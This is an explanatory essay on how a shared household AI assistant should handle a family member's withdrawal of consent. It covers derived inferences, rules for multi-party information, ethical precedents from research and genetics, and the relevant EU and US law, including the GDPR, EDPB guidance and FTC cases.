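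The European Union and California both give people some rights over inferences drawn about them. In the European Union, an inference about an identifiable person is that person's personal data even if they supplied none of the information behind it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But PANELFIT's *Fairness with respect to data subjects’ rights* notes that the right to take one's data to another company does not cover inferences. In California, people have a right to know what a business has inferred about them, according to the California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022). But the state's right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from the consumer", as quoted in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), and an inference doesn't obviously fit that description.

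The idea that conclusions belong to whoever drew them applies much better to Ben than to the operator. Ben saw Dana at breakfast every day and came to think she was low. That is his opinion of someone he knows, and her withdrawal of consent can't oblige him to give it up. But nobody in the house or at the company concluded that she may move out, so deleting that entry doesn't take away anyone's opinion.

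### Keeping, recomputing or deleting

Dana's case for removing a derived entry is stronger the fewer people whose information it draws on, the more it still describes her, and the more it affects how the assistant or her family treats her.

| Derived entry | Rests on | Still describes Dana? | Guides action towards her? | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile fact (2) | Dana | Yes | Yes | Delete |
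| "May move out" (4) | Ben's remark, Dana's calendar | Yes, perhaps wrongly | Yes | Delete |
| Meal plan (6) | Four people | Indirectly | Yes, to protect her | Keep while she eats there |
| 20 degrees (7) | Four people | By subtraction | A little | Choose a new setting |
| Model improvements | Very many users | Not usually | Not her in particular | Usually keep |

Keeping the profile fact would defeat Dana's withdrawal, because the fact repeats what her deleted message said. Recomputing it without her information would amount to deleting it, since there would be nothing left to compute it from.

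Recomputing the inference may be worse than doing nothing. If the software runs again with only Ben's remark, it may make the same guess on weaker evidence, this time after Dana has withdrawn her consent. Deleting the guess would deprive Ana of an early warning that she might lose the rent, but she can ask her sister. The operator also needs to delete whatever the software built on the guess, such as the holiday plan for three, if it can trace those entries.

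While Dana eats with the family, the safety argument for keeping the bare fact of her allergy also applies to the meal plan. It rules out recomputing the plan without that fact, or deleting the plan and letting the assistant write another. A visitor who sees a nut-free menu may still guess that somebody has an allergy. The operator can reveal less by storing "no nuts" as a kitchen rule, without Dana's name or the reason. The family can drop the rule once she has moved out.

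Suppose an assistant set the thermostat to 20 by averaging four people's preferences, and Dana, who asked for 24, withdraws her consent. If the assistant deletes her 24 but keeps the setting and the other three preferences, anyone who can see them can calculate hers. Recomputing the average without her also reveals it, because the setting changes to 18.7, and makes the house colder for Dana, who still lives there. It would be better to delete the average and ask the household to choose a temperature. Dana can still argue for a warmer house. If the others choose 20 again because they have seen her shivering, the new setting is based on their decision rather than on what she told the assistant.

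The case for keeping improvements to the operator's model is much better. If the model learned from millions of conversations, retraining it without Dana's would be expensive and would probably make no difference that anyone could detect. However, even if her conversations had little effect on the model on average, it could still reproduce a particular sentence of hers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, European regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, depending on whether someone can extract the data.

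The argument also weakens when many people leave. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that under differential privacy, the protection for a group shrinks in proportion to its size. Under their standard, a company could keep using a model even after everyone whose data trained it had asked for deletion, because each person's share was negligible, although together they supplied everything the model learned.

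A small share also shouldn't excuse an operator that never had valid consent. Cohen and colleagues say that differential privacy should not let a company keep what it gained from improperly obtained data, and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models built on such data. If Dana agreed to training and later changed her mind, the operator can reasonably keep the improved model and leave her data out of the next round of training. If Ben switched on the assistant for the whole home and nobody asked Dana, the operator can't defend itself by saying it took little from her.

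## Who decides about information that concerns several people?

Nobody else in the house has much of a claim to Dana's message about her antidepressant. Ben's remark that she has been low since losing her job is a harder case because it is about Dana but Ben made it. The rent agreement is also harder because Ana and Dana both supplied it. Suppose Dana wants the operator to delete the remark and the agreement, but Ben wants to keep his remark and Ana wants to keep the agreement. The operator can't satisfy everyone, so it needs a rule for who decides.

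### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that whoever supplied the information decides. Software can easily record who typed what, and in at least one proposed design, *AIM* (2026), a shared memory belongs to the user who created it. Under this rule, Ben can keep his remark about Dana's health, and Dana has no say over it. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a paper on memory shared by several users and AI agents, recommends letting people inspect and delete what a system learned from them. Read literally, this would let Dana inspect and delete her own message but not Ben's remark, because the assistant learned that from him.

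If the person concerned decides instead, Dana can delete the remark, even if Ben made it while asking how to help her.

Neither rule settles who controls the rent agreement, because both sisters supplied it and it concerns them both. If Ana had typed it in alone, the supplier rule would give her sole control of it, even though it would bind Dana just as much.

Two stricter rules can break such ties. Everyone concerned must agree either to keep an item, which lets any one of them have it deleted, or to delete it, which lets any one of them have it kept.

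| Rule | Ben's remark | Rent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever supplied it decides | Stays | No answer |
| Whoever it concerns decides | Goes if it concerns only Dana; otherwise no answer | No answer |
| Everyone concerned must agree to keep it | Goes | Goes |
| Everyone concerned must agree to delete it | Goes if it concerns only Dana; otherwise stays | Stays |

Much depends on whether the remark also concerns Ben. "Dana has been low" seems to be about her alone, but "I'm worried about Dana, she's been so low" is also about his worry. An operator that used the last rule would let Ben's choice of words decide whether Dana could delete the remark.

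The two stricter rules also become more lopsided as groups grow. If each person concerned has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, someone will object to an item about two people about 10% of the time, and to an item about ten colleagues about 40% of the time. A large team would lose a lot of information if everyone had to agree to keep it, and would rarely delete anything if deletion required everyone's agreement.

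More importantly, neither rule gives a good result for both items. If one person's objection is enough to delete an item, Dana can erase Ana's record of what Dana owes. If an item stays whenever one person objects to deleting it, Ben can keep a description of Dana's mental health where Cleo can ask the assistant about it.

Group photos on social media raise a similar problem, because the person who uploads a photo usually decides who sees it. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, proposed software that mediates between the people in the photo. It withholds the photo if sharing it would harm one of them, shares it if nobody would be harmed and sharing is important to somebody, and otherwise follows the majority. In a user study, the software matched what participants would have done themselves more often than earlier methods did.

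By that standard, the assistant should not repeat Ben's remark to the family. The rent agreement is less clear, because Dana could say that a record of her debt harms her. The standard would rule out that objection only if "harm" meant more than being held to a promise. Such and Criado were deciding who could see a photo, which stays on somebody's phone even if nobody shares it. An operator can likewise decide who may see an item separately from whether to delete it. For example, it could take the rent agreement out of the family's shared answers and let only the two sisters open it.

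### The father in his daughter's questionnaire

In the summer of 1998, a father opened a questionnaire from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), where his daughter was taking part in a long-running study of twins. It included questions about her parents and her twin. He complained that the rest of the family was in effect taking part in research without having agreed to it, and the authorities upheld his complaint, according to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003). In January 2000, federal regulators suspended all of the university's research on human subjects, more than a thousand studies. Amber reports in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* that the studies resumed by the end of the month. The last restrictions remained until the spring of 2001.

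The daughter was in Ben's position and the father was in Dana's. The case doesn't establish that the person described gets to decide, because regulators gave administrative reasons for the suspension. An ethics committee can also waive the need for consent from people whom a participant describes, for example if the risk to them is minimal and asking them all would be impracticable.

Many researchers thought the father wasn't a research subject, since the questionnaire asked only for hearsay about him. Lenn Murrelle, who helped run the twin registry at VCU, told VCU News (2001) that researchers had collected family histories for at least 50 years. Such histories had been essential in proving that breast cancer in the family raises a woman's own risk. If everyone mentioned in a medical history had to consent, few people could give one. Similarly, Ben could hardly ask an assistant for advice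 about his marriage if he first needed Ana's permission.

Two groups then advised the government on when a person mentioned by a research participant should also count as a research subject. One of them, the federal advisory committee NHRPAC, said in *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) that a mention alone does not make someone a subject. It told ethics committees to consider how much information the researchers collect about the person, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without revealing who it describes, and how treating that person as a subject would affect the original participant.

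In NIH's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), the agency's advisers were more permissive. They said that what a participant reports about a relative as background to the participant's own life is generally not private, and they thought that a word like "father", without a name, doesn't usually make someone readily identifiable. But they said researchers who need to check whether the participant's account is true should recruit the relative too.

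This advice suits a university better than a home. A researcher would need some effort to learn who "my sister-in-law" is, but Cleo would know at once. The NIH's advisers also reasoned that such background information is less private because nobody has verified it. In a household, an unverified remark can do more damage than a verified one, because the assistant may draw further conclusions from it, as it did when it inferred that Dana may move out.

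The advisory committee's factors are more useful. Ben made only one remark, but it was about Dana's health and her job, and anonymizing it would not hide her identity in a household of four. Ben would lose little if the remark were visible only to him, whereas deleting it might deprive him of the advice he had asked for.

Marianne Elliott, a research administrator who had worked with the federal oversight office, thought the father was angry mainly because nobody had asked him. She suggested that ethics committees consider whether a reasonable person would want to be asked. Dana would probably want the assistant to ask her before saving an account of her mood, but not before saving the fact that she drinks tea.

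### Family genes as a joint account

Doctors normally keep a patient's test results confidential, even from relatives. Parker and Lucassen argued that doctors should instead treat genetic information like a joint bank account, because relatives share their genes. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* explains that doctors would then routinely share the information with the family unless doing so put the patient at risk of serious harm. The comparison isn't exact, because either holder of a joint bank account can usually empty it, whereas Parker and Lucassen were arguing for relatives to have access to the information, not for any one of them to be able to destroy it.

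Lucassen later compared views with Angus Clarke, a geneticist who considers a person's genetic status mostly their own business. *In the family* (Lucassen and Clarke, 2021) discusses John, who has an inherited condition that often leads to bowel cancer. Each of his three children has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and regular examinations could save their lives. A laboratory can test them more reliably if it knows John's exact mutation.

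Lucassen and Clarke agree that the laboratory should be free to use the finding of John's mutation for his relatives even if he objects, but that the details of his own illness should remain confidential. They disagree about why. Lucassen regards the mutation as family information. Clarke thinks the technical result belongs more to the laboratory and the health service than to John or his family, and that John's control over it can't override the duty to care for his relatives. They prefer to discuss who should have access to the finding rather than who owns it. They say that letting John veto its use would impose a perverse "obligation to forget" on the laboratory.

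Their distinction works well for the rent agreement. Ana should have access to the terms and payments whether or not Dana agrees, but Dana's reasons for paying late in May are personal, like the details of John's illness.

This argument is much weaker as a defense of keeping Ben's remark in the shared memory. John's mutation may also be a fact about his children's bodies, and they can act on it. Dana's mood affects the people she lives with, but that doesn't make it a fact about them. If it did, relatives could claim access to almost anything about each other.

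Lucassen and Clarke also disagree more when relatives can do less with the information. They discuss an English case in which a man with Huntington's disease, which has no effective treatment, refused to let his doctors tell his daughters, one of whom was pregnant. Lucassen thinks the doctors could have alerted the pregnant daughter to her own risk without revealing his diagnosis. Clarke gives more weight to his refusal, although both think a carefully worded hint might have resolved the problem. Ben's claim is weaker than the pregnant daughter's because he already knows what he said.

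Separating shared facts from personal ones doesn't always protect the person, either. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* says that relatives can often identify the patient even from a general warning, because modern families are small. Dana's household is small enough to have the same problem.

### What people expect when they confide

Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management describes how people handle private information once someone else knows it. According to Petronio and Reierson's *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality*, people believe they own their private information and have a right to control it. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner. Ideally the two then agree on who else may know. If they don't, one of them may spread the information in a way the other didn't expect, which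 the theory calls "boundary turbulence".

Co-ownership in this sense brings duties as well as access. If Dana told Ben over breakfast how low she felt, she can't take the knowledge back, but she would still expect a say in who else hears about it. If Ben tells an assistant that also answers Cleo's questions, he is passing it on. Petronio and Reierson cite a study of parents who had told others about a child's medical condition, in which other family members were the most likely to pass the information on without the parents' permission.

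The theory describes what people believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. It also fits Ben's remark less well if Dana never confided in him and he only noticed that she had stopped getting up for breakfast. He would still owe her ordinary discretion, but he would not have broken an understanding between them.

People also sometimes give each other a say when no rule requires it. In Healthtalk's *Jade*, a 25-year-old woman describes a study of twins that she and her sister had joined as babies. They stopped when she was about 12, possibly because they found some questions and tests intrusive. In 2019 she was considering rejoining but first wanted to make sure her sister was happy with it. ALSPAC, the Bristol cohort, would let each of them decide alone. Jade may have felt that her answers would partly describe her sister, or she may just have wanted company, since as a child she disliked being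 separated from her sister for the tests.

One interview is weak evidence of how common this is. But *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) studied how groups decide whether to share content they own together, and found that some participants in the minority also switched sides to help others protect their privacy. Families will rarely need a formal rule while they treat each other this way, but it becomes important when they are no longer inclined to.

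### Is the assistant the family's notebook?

The remaining members can extend the comparison between the assistant and Ben's diary by arguing that the assistant is like a diary the whole family keeps. This is a better argument than claiming that they own the information.

1. People may remember what they lived through and write it down.
2. The assistant is the notebook in which the remaining members do this.
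3. Nobody can make people give up their notes just because the notes mention them.
4. So the remaining members may keep what the assistant holds about Dana.

Most people would accept the first premise, and family life is hard to imagine without it. The philosopher Rima Basu, who argues that people sometimes have a duty to forget, also accepts most of it. *The Importance of Forgetting* (Basu, 2022) discusses Lila, a character in Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend* who wants to vanish without a trace. Her friend Elena refuses to forget her and writes down her story. Basu thinks Lila asks too much. By the same reasoning, Dana can't demand that Ana forget she ever lived there.

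But Basu thinks people may ask others to let go of stories that no longer fit them. If parents keep thinking of a child in terms of the life they imagined before the child came out, they wrong the child, because part of being someone is having some control over how others see you. People should also forget what they learned by violating someone's privacy. Other considerations can outweigh this duty, such as the public's interest in learning about misconduct.

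Ben's remark could go out of date in this way. If Dana finds a job in the autumn and feels better, her family will keep treating her as fragile because the assistant still describes her as feeling low.

Basu assumes, controversially, that a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. Basu also has to explain how anyone can have a duty to forget when people can't forget at will, and replies that they have some indirect control, for instance by not dwelling on a memory. Both difficulties are less serious for an assistant, because storing an entry and showing it to someone are actions, and the operator can choose to stop doing either.

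Basu also distinguishes three kinds of forgetting, which are more useful here than a choice between keeping and deleting. No-trace forgetting removes everything. Archival forgetting leaves something retrievable but out of mind, like an old email on page 137 of an inbox. Siloed forgetting isolates a memory so that it doesn't influence other thoughts. Archiving would suit the rent agreement, which Ana could look up when she needed it. If it weren't archived, the assistant might mention the late payment in May every time the sisters discussed money, long after Ana had forgiven it. Ben's remark, if he keeps it, needs to be siloed so that the software doesn't use it to draw conclusions about Dana or to answer anyone else.

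The second premise is much weaker than the first, because an assistant differs from a notebook in several ways. Someone who keeps a diary chooses what to write and leaves out most of the day. An assistant can save a passing remark without being asked, as ChatGPT apparently did for almost all of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined. It may therefore keep a fuller record of Dana than anyone in the family would have written.

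It is also far easier to search. Basu compares looking through a box of old letters with searching an inbox, and discusses Mario Costeja González, whose past debts came up whenever somebody searched for his name. In 2014, Europe's top court let the old newspaper notices about his home stay online but made Google remove its links to them. The notices had existed for years, but the search engine showed them to people who would never have gone to a newspaper archive. The kitchen speaker could likewise reveal Ben's remark to people who would never have looked for it.

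An assistant can also combine Ben's remark with Dana's calendar, which a paper notebook can't do. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that end up involving people other than their main user. It describes research in which personal agents combined messages, emails and calendars to infer sensitive information about people in the user's life.

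Finally, when Ben confides in the assistant instead of a diary, the company that operates it stores what he said about Dana and, depending on the settings, may use it for training. In Petronio's terms, Dana now has another co-owner of her information whom she didn't choose.

These are differences of degree, since people also keep diaries on laptops, where they can search them, and often back them up to a company's servers. An operator can therefore make its product more like a notebook. It could start by storing Ben's remark where only he can read it. He should also be able to choose what to save, and the software should not draw conclusions from the remark or train on it.

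The third premise conflates keeping notes with showing them to people. Ben may keep his diary, but it doesn't follow that he may read it aloud at dinner. Basu gives the starker example of a jilted ex who posts intimate pictures online. The ex was part of the relationship too, but that doesn't give them the right to publish the pictures.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too broad, because only items 3 and 5 record things the remaining members experienced and entered into the assistant themselves. Dana wrote the message about her antidepressant, and nobody wrote the inference that she may move out. The argument also applies to Dana, since she lived through the same months and used the same notebook. If Ana may keep the rent agreement for that reason, Dana may take a copy of it with her.

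### When some members have power over others

Each of the four rules depends on people being able to say what they want without fear. Chen and colleagues found that sharing an assistant can make this difficult. In the studies they reviewed, people who shared an account left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or stopped sharing because they expected the others to look. Some members used the visible history to check whether others were following the rules. Private questions about a disagreement were sometimes used in a confrontation with the person they were about. The evidence about homes is limited, because only six of the 118 risks in the review came from studies of households and families.

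If Ana and Ben separate, both may want the assistant's record of the past five years. Petronio and Reierson point out that people can't go on using the same privacy rules with a former spouse. Ana may now want to hide things from Ben that she was happy for him to see while they were married. If either of them can block a deletion, Ben can keep the whole record, but if either can delete an item alone, Ana or Ben could destroy the record of who paid the mortgage.

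Neither parent needs a veto over most of this information. Both need Cleo's timetable and the record of their shared debts, so each can have a copy. Neither needs what the other asked the assistant about the marriage. The harder problem is that one of them probably holds the account. If Ben does, he may be able to read or erase information while they are still arguing about who should have it. A rule that requires Ana's agreement won't help her if the software lets him act without it.

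Any rule that requires agreement is dangerous when one person can force the other to agree, since an abuser may want some records destroyed and others kept. Even asking for an abusive partner's agreement could put the victim at risk, because he would learn from the request that she is preparing to leave.

Someone abused by a partner needs to be able to hide information about herself from the shared memory immediately, without anyone's agreement and without the rest of the household being notified. But the operator usually can't tell which of two people is the abuser, and an abusive partner could use the same control to conceal what he had done. Hiding an item is therefore safer than erasing it at once, because the operator can reverse a mistake. The victim still has to trust the operator to keep the hidden copy away from someone who may know her passwords.

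If Cleo, a teenager, wants to withdraw and her parent Ben wants her to stay, he can reasonably say that he is responsible for her. Chen and colleagues describe families in which parents inspected a child's history, screened prompts or required permission before the child used the assistant. These measures gave the parents oversight but left the children with less control over otherwise personal conversations.

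Cleo has an unusually strong interest in being able to leave, because most of what an assistant knows about a 14-year-old will be out of date by the time she is 20, and much of it will come from other people. Basu notes that the first juvenile courts in the United States destroyed records so that young people could outgrow their mistakes. Jade, who was enrolled in a study as a baby, thinks researchers should check that children are still happy to take part as they grow older and understand more.

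Ben can keep the information he needs to look after the child, and he may need to act on a message that suggests she is in danger now. Neither need justifies refusing her withdrawal of consent so that he can read her old conversations. He can still decide whether she may have a speaker in her bedroom, because setting rules for a child doesn't require a permanent record of her.

When one of five colleagues resigns, she may have written most of the team's notes on a product. Under the supplier rule, she alone would decide what happens to those notes, so she could take years of work away from the others. The employer therefore has a good case for keeping what she recorded as part of her job.

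An employer can't justify keeping everything about a former employee by calling the assistant the company's notebook. The first premise of the notebook argument is about people and their memories, and a company has no personal life to look back on. Her colleagues may remember that she lost her temper in a meeting, but that gives the employer no reason to keep a searchable entry about it after she leaves. It has even less reason to keep the software's guess that she was looking for another job.

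The employee is also in a worse position to object than Dana, who still lives with her family and can ask what the assistant says about her. The employee loses access on her last day, but her former colleagues can keep asking the assistant about her. Unless she sees the entries about her before she leaves, she may never learn that there was anything to object to.

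## What does the law require when one member withdraws?

In the European Union, Dana can make the operator erase much of what the assistant holds about her. In the United States, her rights depend on her state and on who supplied the information. Lawmakers did not write either set of rules with shared memory in mind, so both are much clearer about her own messages than about information she shares with her relatives.

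The main European law is the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It governs the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it.

### Does data protection law apply inside a home?

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts individuals who process data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, Ben would need a legal justification for putting Dana's hospital appointment in the family diary.

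The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish worker who had written about her colleagues on a website, including that one had injured her foot. The court held that the exemption didn't cover pages that anyone on the internet could read.

The CJEU set another limit in *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). After somebody broke his windows several times, Ryneš put up a camera that filmed the public footpath as well as his front door. The court held that this was not a purely household activity. But according to the court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), data protection law could still take account of his interest in protecting his family.

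Ben's remark to the kitchen speaker probably falls within the exemption as long as it isn't shared outside the family. If the assistant also stores pictures of passers-by from a doorbell camera, the exemption probably doesn't cover those.

The exemption covers Ben but not the operator. According to one of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Dana therefore has rights under the GDPR against the operator but not against Ben.

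The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data, and fewer on a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. An operator looks like a controller if it designs the assistant's software to select which facts to extract and what to infer from them. If the operator were instead Ben's processor and Ben were exempt, nobody would have to answer Dana. The operator might argue that it only stores notes on Ben's behalf, which is plausible for an online diary but weak for an assistant that extracts facts and draws inferences in this way.

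### Consent, contract or legitimate interest

Dana can withdraw consent only if the operator relied on it. A controller needs one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and three of them are likely in a home:

- **Consent** from the person the data concern.
- **Contract**, if the processing is necessary to perform a contract with that person.
- **Legitimate interest** of the controller or somebody else, unless the person's own interests outweigh it.

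The most relevant official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) distinguish three kinds of users:

| User | Who this is | What the operator may do with their data |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Someone who bought the device or set up an account | Answer requests under the contract; usually get consent for anything more |
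| Non-registered | Someone who knowingly uses another person's assistant | Answer their requests, and nothing else |
| Accidental | Someone who triggers the assistant without knowing it | Delete the data, unless it has a valid basis for each purpose |

If Dana accepted an invitation and made her own profile, she is probably a registered user. If Ben switched on the assistant for the whole home and she started talking to it, she is non-registered, and the operator should have answered her questions without building a lasting profile of her. The board reasons that the operator would need consent for the profile and must be able to attribute that consent to a specific person.

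Alice, the nanny whose name a user saved, fits none of the three groups if she has never spoken to the assistant. The GDPR still gives her rights over information about her, but the board wrote these guidelines mainly about people whose voices a device picks up. It also wrote them before assistants with persistent memory became common.

An operator may prefer to rely on contract rather than consent, because a user can't end a contract just by withdrawing consent to data processing. The EDPB accepts that personalisation can sometimes be part of the service a registered user requested. That depends on how the operator promotes the assistant, what an average user expects and whether the assistant works without personalisation. An operator that markets its assistant as remembering a family's routines has a fairly good argument that memory is part of the contract. Training models to improve the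 service does not normally count as necessary for the contract, and profiling for advertising always needs consent.

Ben's contract doesn't cover Dana's data, because this basis requires a contract with the person whose data the operator processes. If Dana has her own contract, she can close her profile, and the operator then no longer needs her data to serve her.

The law is stricter about health data. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless one of its exceptions applies, and neither an ordinary contract nor a legitimate interest is an exception. Explicit consent is almost the only exception available to a household assistant. The message about the antidepressant is clearly health data. In Lindqvist's case, the CJEU treated the mention of an injured foot as health data, so Ben's remark that Dana has been low may also qualify.

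Voice IDs also require explicit consent, because they are biometric data that identify a person. The EDPB says operators should offer another way to identify users, since people who can't refuse a voice ID haven't freely agreed to one.

### What withdrawal stops

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a member consented by tapping a button in an app, the operator can't require them to post a signed letter to withdraw.

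Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If a member withdraws in June, she can't use the withdrawal to claim that it was unlawful for the assistant to mention her antidepressant to another member in March. She would need to show that her consent was invalid from the start, for instance because nobody had told her that the other members could query the memory.

But every later answer that uses the message is new processing, and so is keeping it in the database. An operator that has lost its only legal basis therefore can't stop using the message but store it indefinitely. Article 18 lets Dana ask the operator to freeze some records instead of erasing them in certain cases, such as when she needs them for a legal claim.

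The operator also can't tell Dana that it relies on her consent and then claim another legal basis when she withdraws. In separate guidelines on consent from 2020, the EDPB called this fundamentally unfair.

According to the EDPB, an operator may not train further models on a member's conversations after she withdraws consent, but it need not delete a model it has already trained on them. It should still reduce to an acceptable level the risk that someone could extract personal data from that model. The board also tells operators to avoid models that restrict their ability to honour people's rights, which is difficult advice to follow with a large language model.

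The board also objects to vague warnings that the service will get worse, which could pressure Dana into leaving her data in place. An operator may explain specifically how deleting data can make the assistant less useful.

### When the operator must erase

Article 17 requires a controller to erase personal data without undue delay if the person withdraws consent and there is "no other legal ground for the processing". The United Kingdom has kept this requirement in its own *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. A controller must also erase data that it no longer needs, that it processed unlawfully, or whose processing the person has successfully objected to. It normally has one month to tell the person what it has done.

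The article also covers data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent. Under Article 8, a child can consent alone from the age of 16, but each country may lower that age to as little as 13. At 14, Cleo could have given her own consent in some EU countries, while in others Ana or Ben had to give or authorise it. According to a recital, people can still use this ground for erasure as adults, so Cleo can have the record erased at 18 even if her father objected when she was 14.

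For voice assistants, the EDPB says that users should be able to delete their data as easily as they submitted it, including by voice. An operator that deletes a recording must also be able to delete its transcript. Removing names instead is unlikely to satisfy a deletion request, because people remain recognisable by their voices and by what they say.

The board notes that if an assistant deletes data by voice command without some way to identify the speaker, anyone near the device could erase another person's data. In a shared home, Dana's relatives could delete what she said during an argument.

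The duty to erase has exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists freedom of expression and legal obligations among them. Article 17 also has exceptions for research and legal claims.

A controller may keep data for scientific research if erasing them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This allows European cohort studies to keep some of the data that US research regulators let studies keep. An operator that studies how people use its assistant might call that research, but it would struggle to show that losing one household member's messages would seriously impair the research.

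Ben could invoke the exception for freedom of expression, since his remark is his own speech. This exception is easiest to apply to journalism and other speech addressed to the public. It is uncertain whether it protects a private remark in a family's assistant, and the operator would be relying on Ben's freedom to justify its own storage of the remark.

**Legal claims.** The operator may keep data that someone needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If Dana owes Ana rent, the operator has a good reason to keep the agreement and the payment record. Ana's interest can also provide the legal basis for keeping them, since a legitimate interest can belong to a third party.

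An operator can't refuse to erase data merely because it finds the data useful. The EDPB says a voice assistant provider's own legitimate interests should not exempt it from erasure, because people don't reasonably expect the processing to continue.

The board also distinguishes a request from its consequences. If a user asks the assistant to add a song to a playlist and later has the request deleted, the song stays on the playlist. The evening temperature of 20 degrees is somewhat similar, since it resulted from something Dana told the assistant. The profile fact about her antidepressant is different because it is still a statement about her.

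### Inferences and information about two people

The operator could argue that the entry about Dana moving out is its own analysis and not her personal data. Two CJEU rulings are relevant to that argument, though both concern the GDPR's predecessor, which defined personal data in much the same way.

In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal memos about their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in a memo were personal data but that the official's legal analysis was not. An applicant could check the facts for accuracy, whereas access to the analysis would serve a different purpose, opening government documents to the public.

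In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant asked for his exam script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The EDPB notes in its voice assistant guidelines that the ruling confirmed that personal data can include opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person.

*Nowak* fits better here than *YS*, in which an official applied immigration law to facts about an applicant. The software's guess that "Dana may move out" is itself a claim about Dana, so she can ask the operator for it, dispute it and, unless an exception applies, have it erased. The steps that led the software to the guess may be closer to the analysis in *YS*.

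The court also held in *Nowak* that the examiner's comments were personal data for both the examiner and the candidate, since the same information can relate to several people. On that reasoning, Ben's remark about Dana can be personal data for both of them, and the rent agreement is about both sisters. The court suggested that a candidate might be able to have the answers and comments erased, so the right to erasure can cover another person's opinion. But an exam board keeps comments to judge candidates, which is quite different from Ben asking how to help his sister-in-law.

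The GDPR has no clear rule for cases where two people want opposite things. Under the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not harm other people's rights, but Article 17, which covers erasure, has no equivalent clause. The EDPB says only that each user should exercise their rights "without prejudice to any other users' rights". This supports keeping the rent agreement for Ana, but it doesn't determine whether Ben's wish to keep his remark outweighs Dana's wish to have it erased. The moral case for separating access from erasure may be the most practical guide an operator has.

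### A change that EU governments want

The GDPR's rules on withdrawing consent could soon matter less for AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a new Article 88c would let companies treat developing and operating an AI system as a legitimate interest unless another law requires consent. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people would have an "unconditional right to object".

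National governments agreed on their version on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. But they support letting companies use sensitive data to develop and operate AI, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That could weaken Dana's position on the antidepressant, where the explicit consent requirement now helps her most.

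The privacy campaign group noyb is much more alarmed. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the governments' text would presume that AI companies' interests prevail, even over people who have never been their customers. It also says the text refers only to the existing right to object, which applies in specific cases. If so, the governments have dropped the unconditional right that the Commission proposed. Groups that campaign against a law tend to give it the harshest reading, and White reports that the governments also stressed the need for safeguards.

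Dana can withdraw consent without giving a reason, but to object under the existing rule, she must point to her particular situation. The operator can then refuse if it has compelling grounds that override her interests. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, so negotiations have not begun and the current rules still apply.

### Incomplete deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to have personal data erased. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act when a company breaks the federal children's privacy law or misleads people about what it does with their data.

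In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. They also said that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it left transcripts in some of its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

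The case is close to Dana's first two items, since an operator that erased her message but kept the profile fact would repeat the mistake with the transcripts. But the children's law covers only those under 13, which excludes Dana, an adult, and even Cleo. Dana can instead rely on the rule against deception, which lets the FTC act if the operator tells her it has deleted everything but keeps a copy. An operator that openly promises less may be safe.

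The FTC has since amended its rule for younger children to count voiceprints as personal information and prohibit companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. Companies had to comply by April 2026.

In two earlier cases, the FTC made companies destroy what they had built from the data:

- **Everalbum (2021)** ran a photo storage app. The FTC said that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.
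- **WW (2022)**, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app that children as young as eight used. The FTC said it had collected their data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

Both orders punished companies for how they had obtained or handled data. Neither establishes that a company must destroy a model because a user who validly agreed to training has changed their mind. European regulators don't require that either.

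### State deletion rights and other people's information

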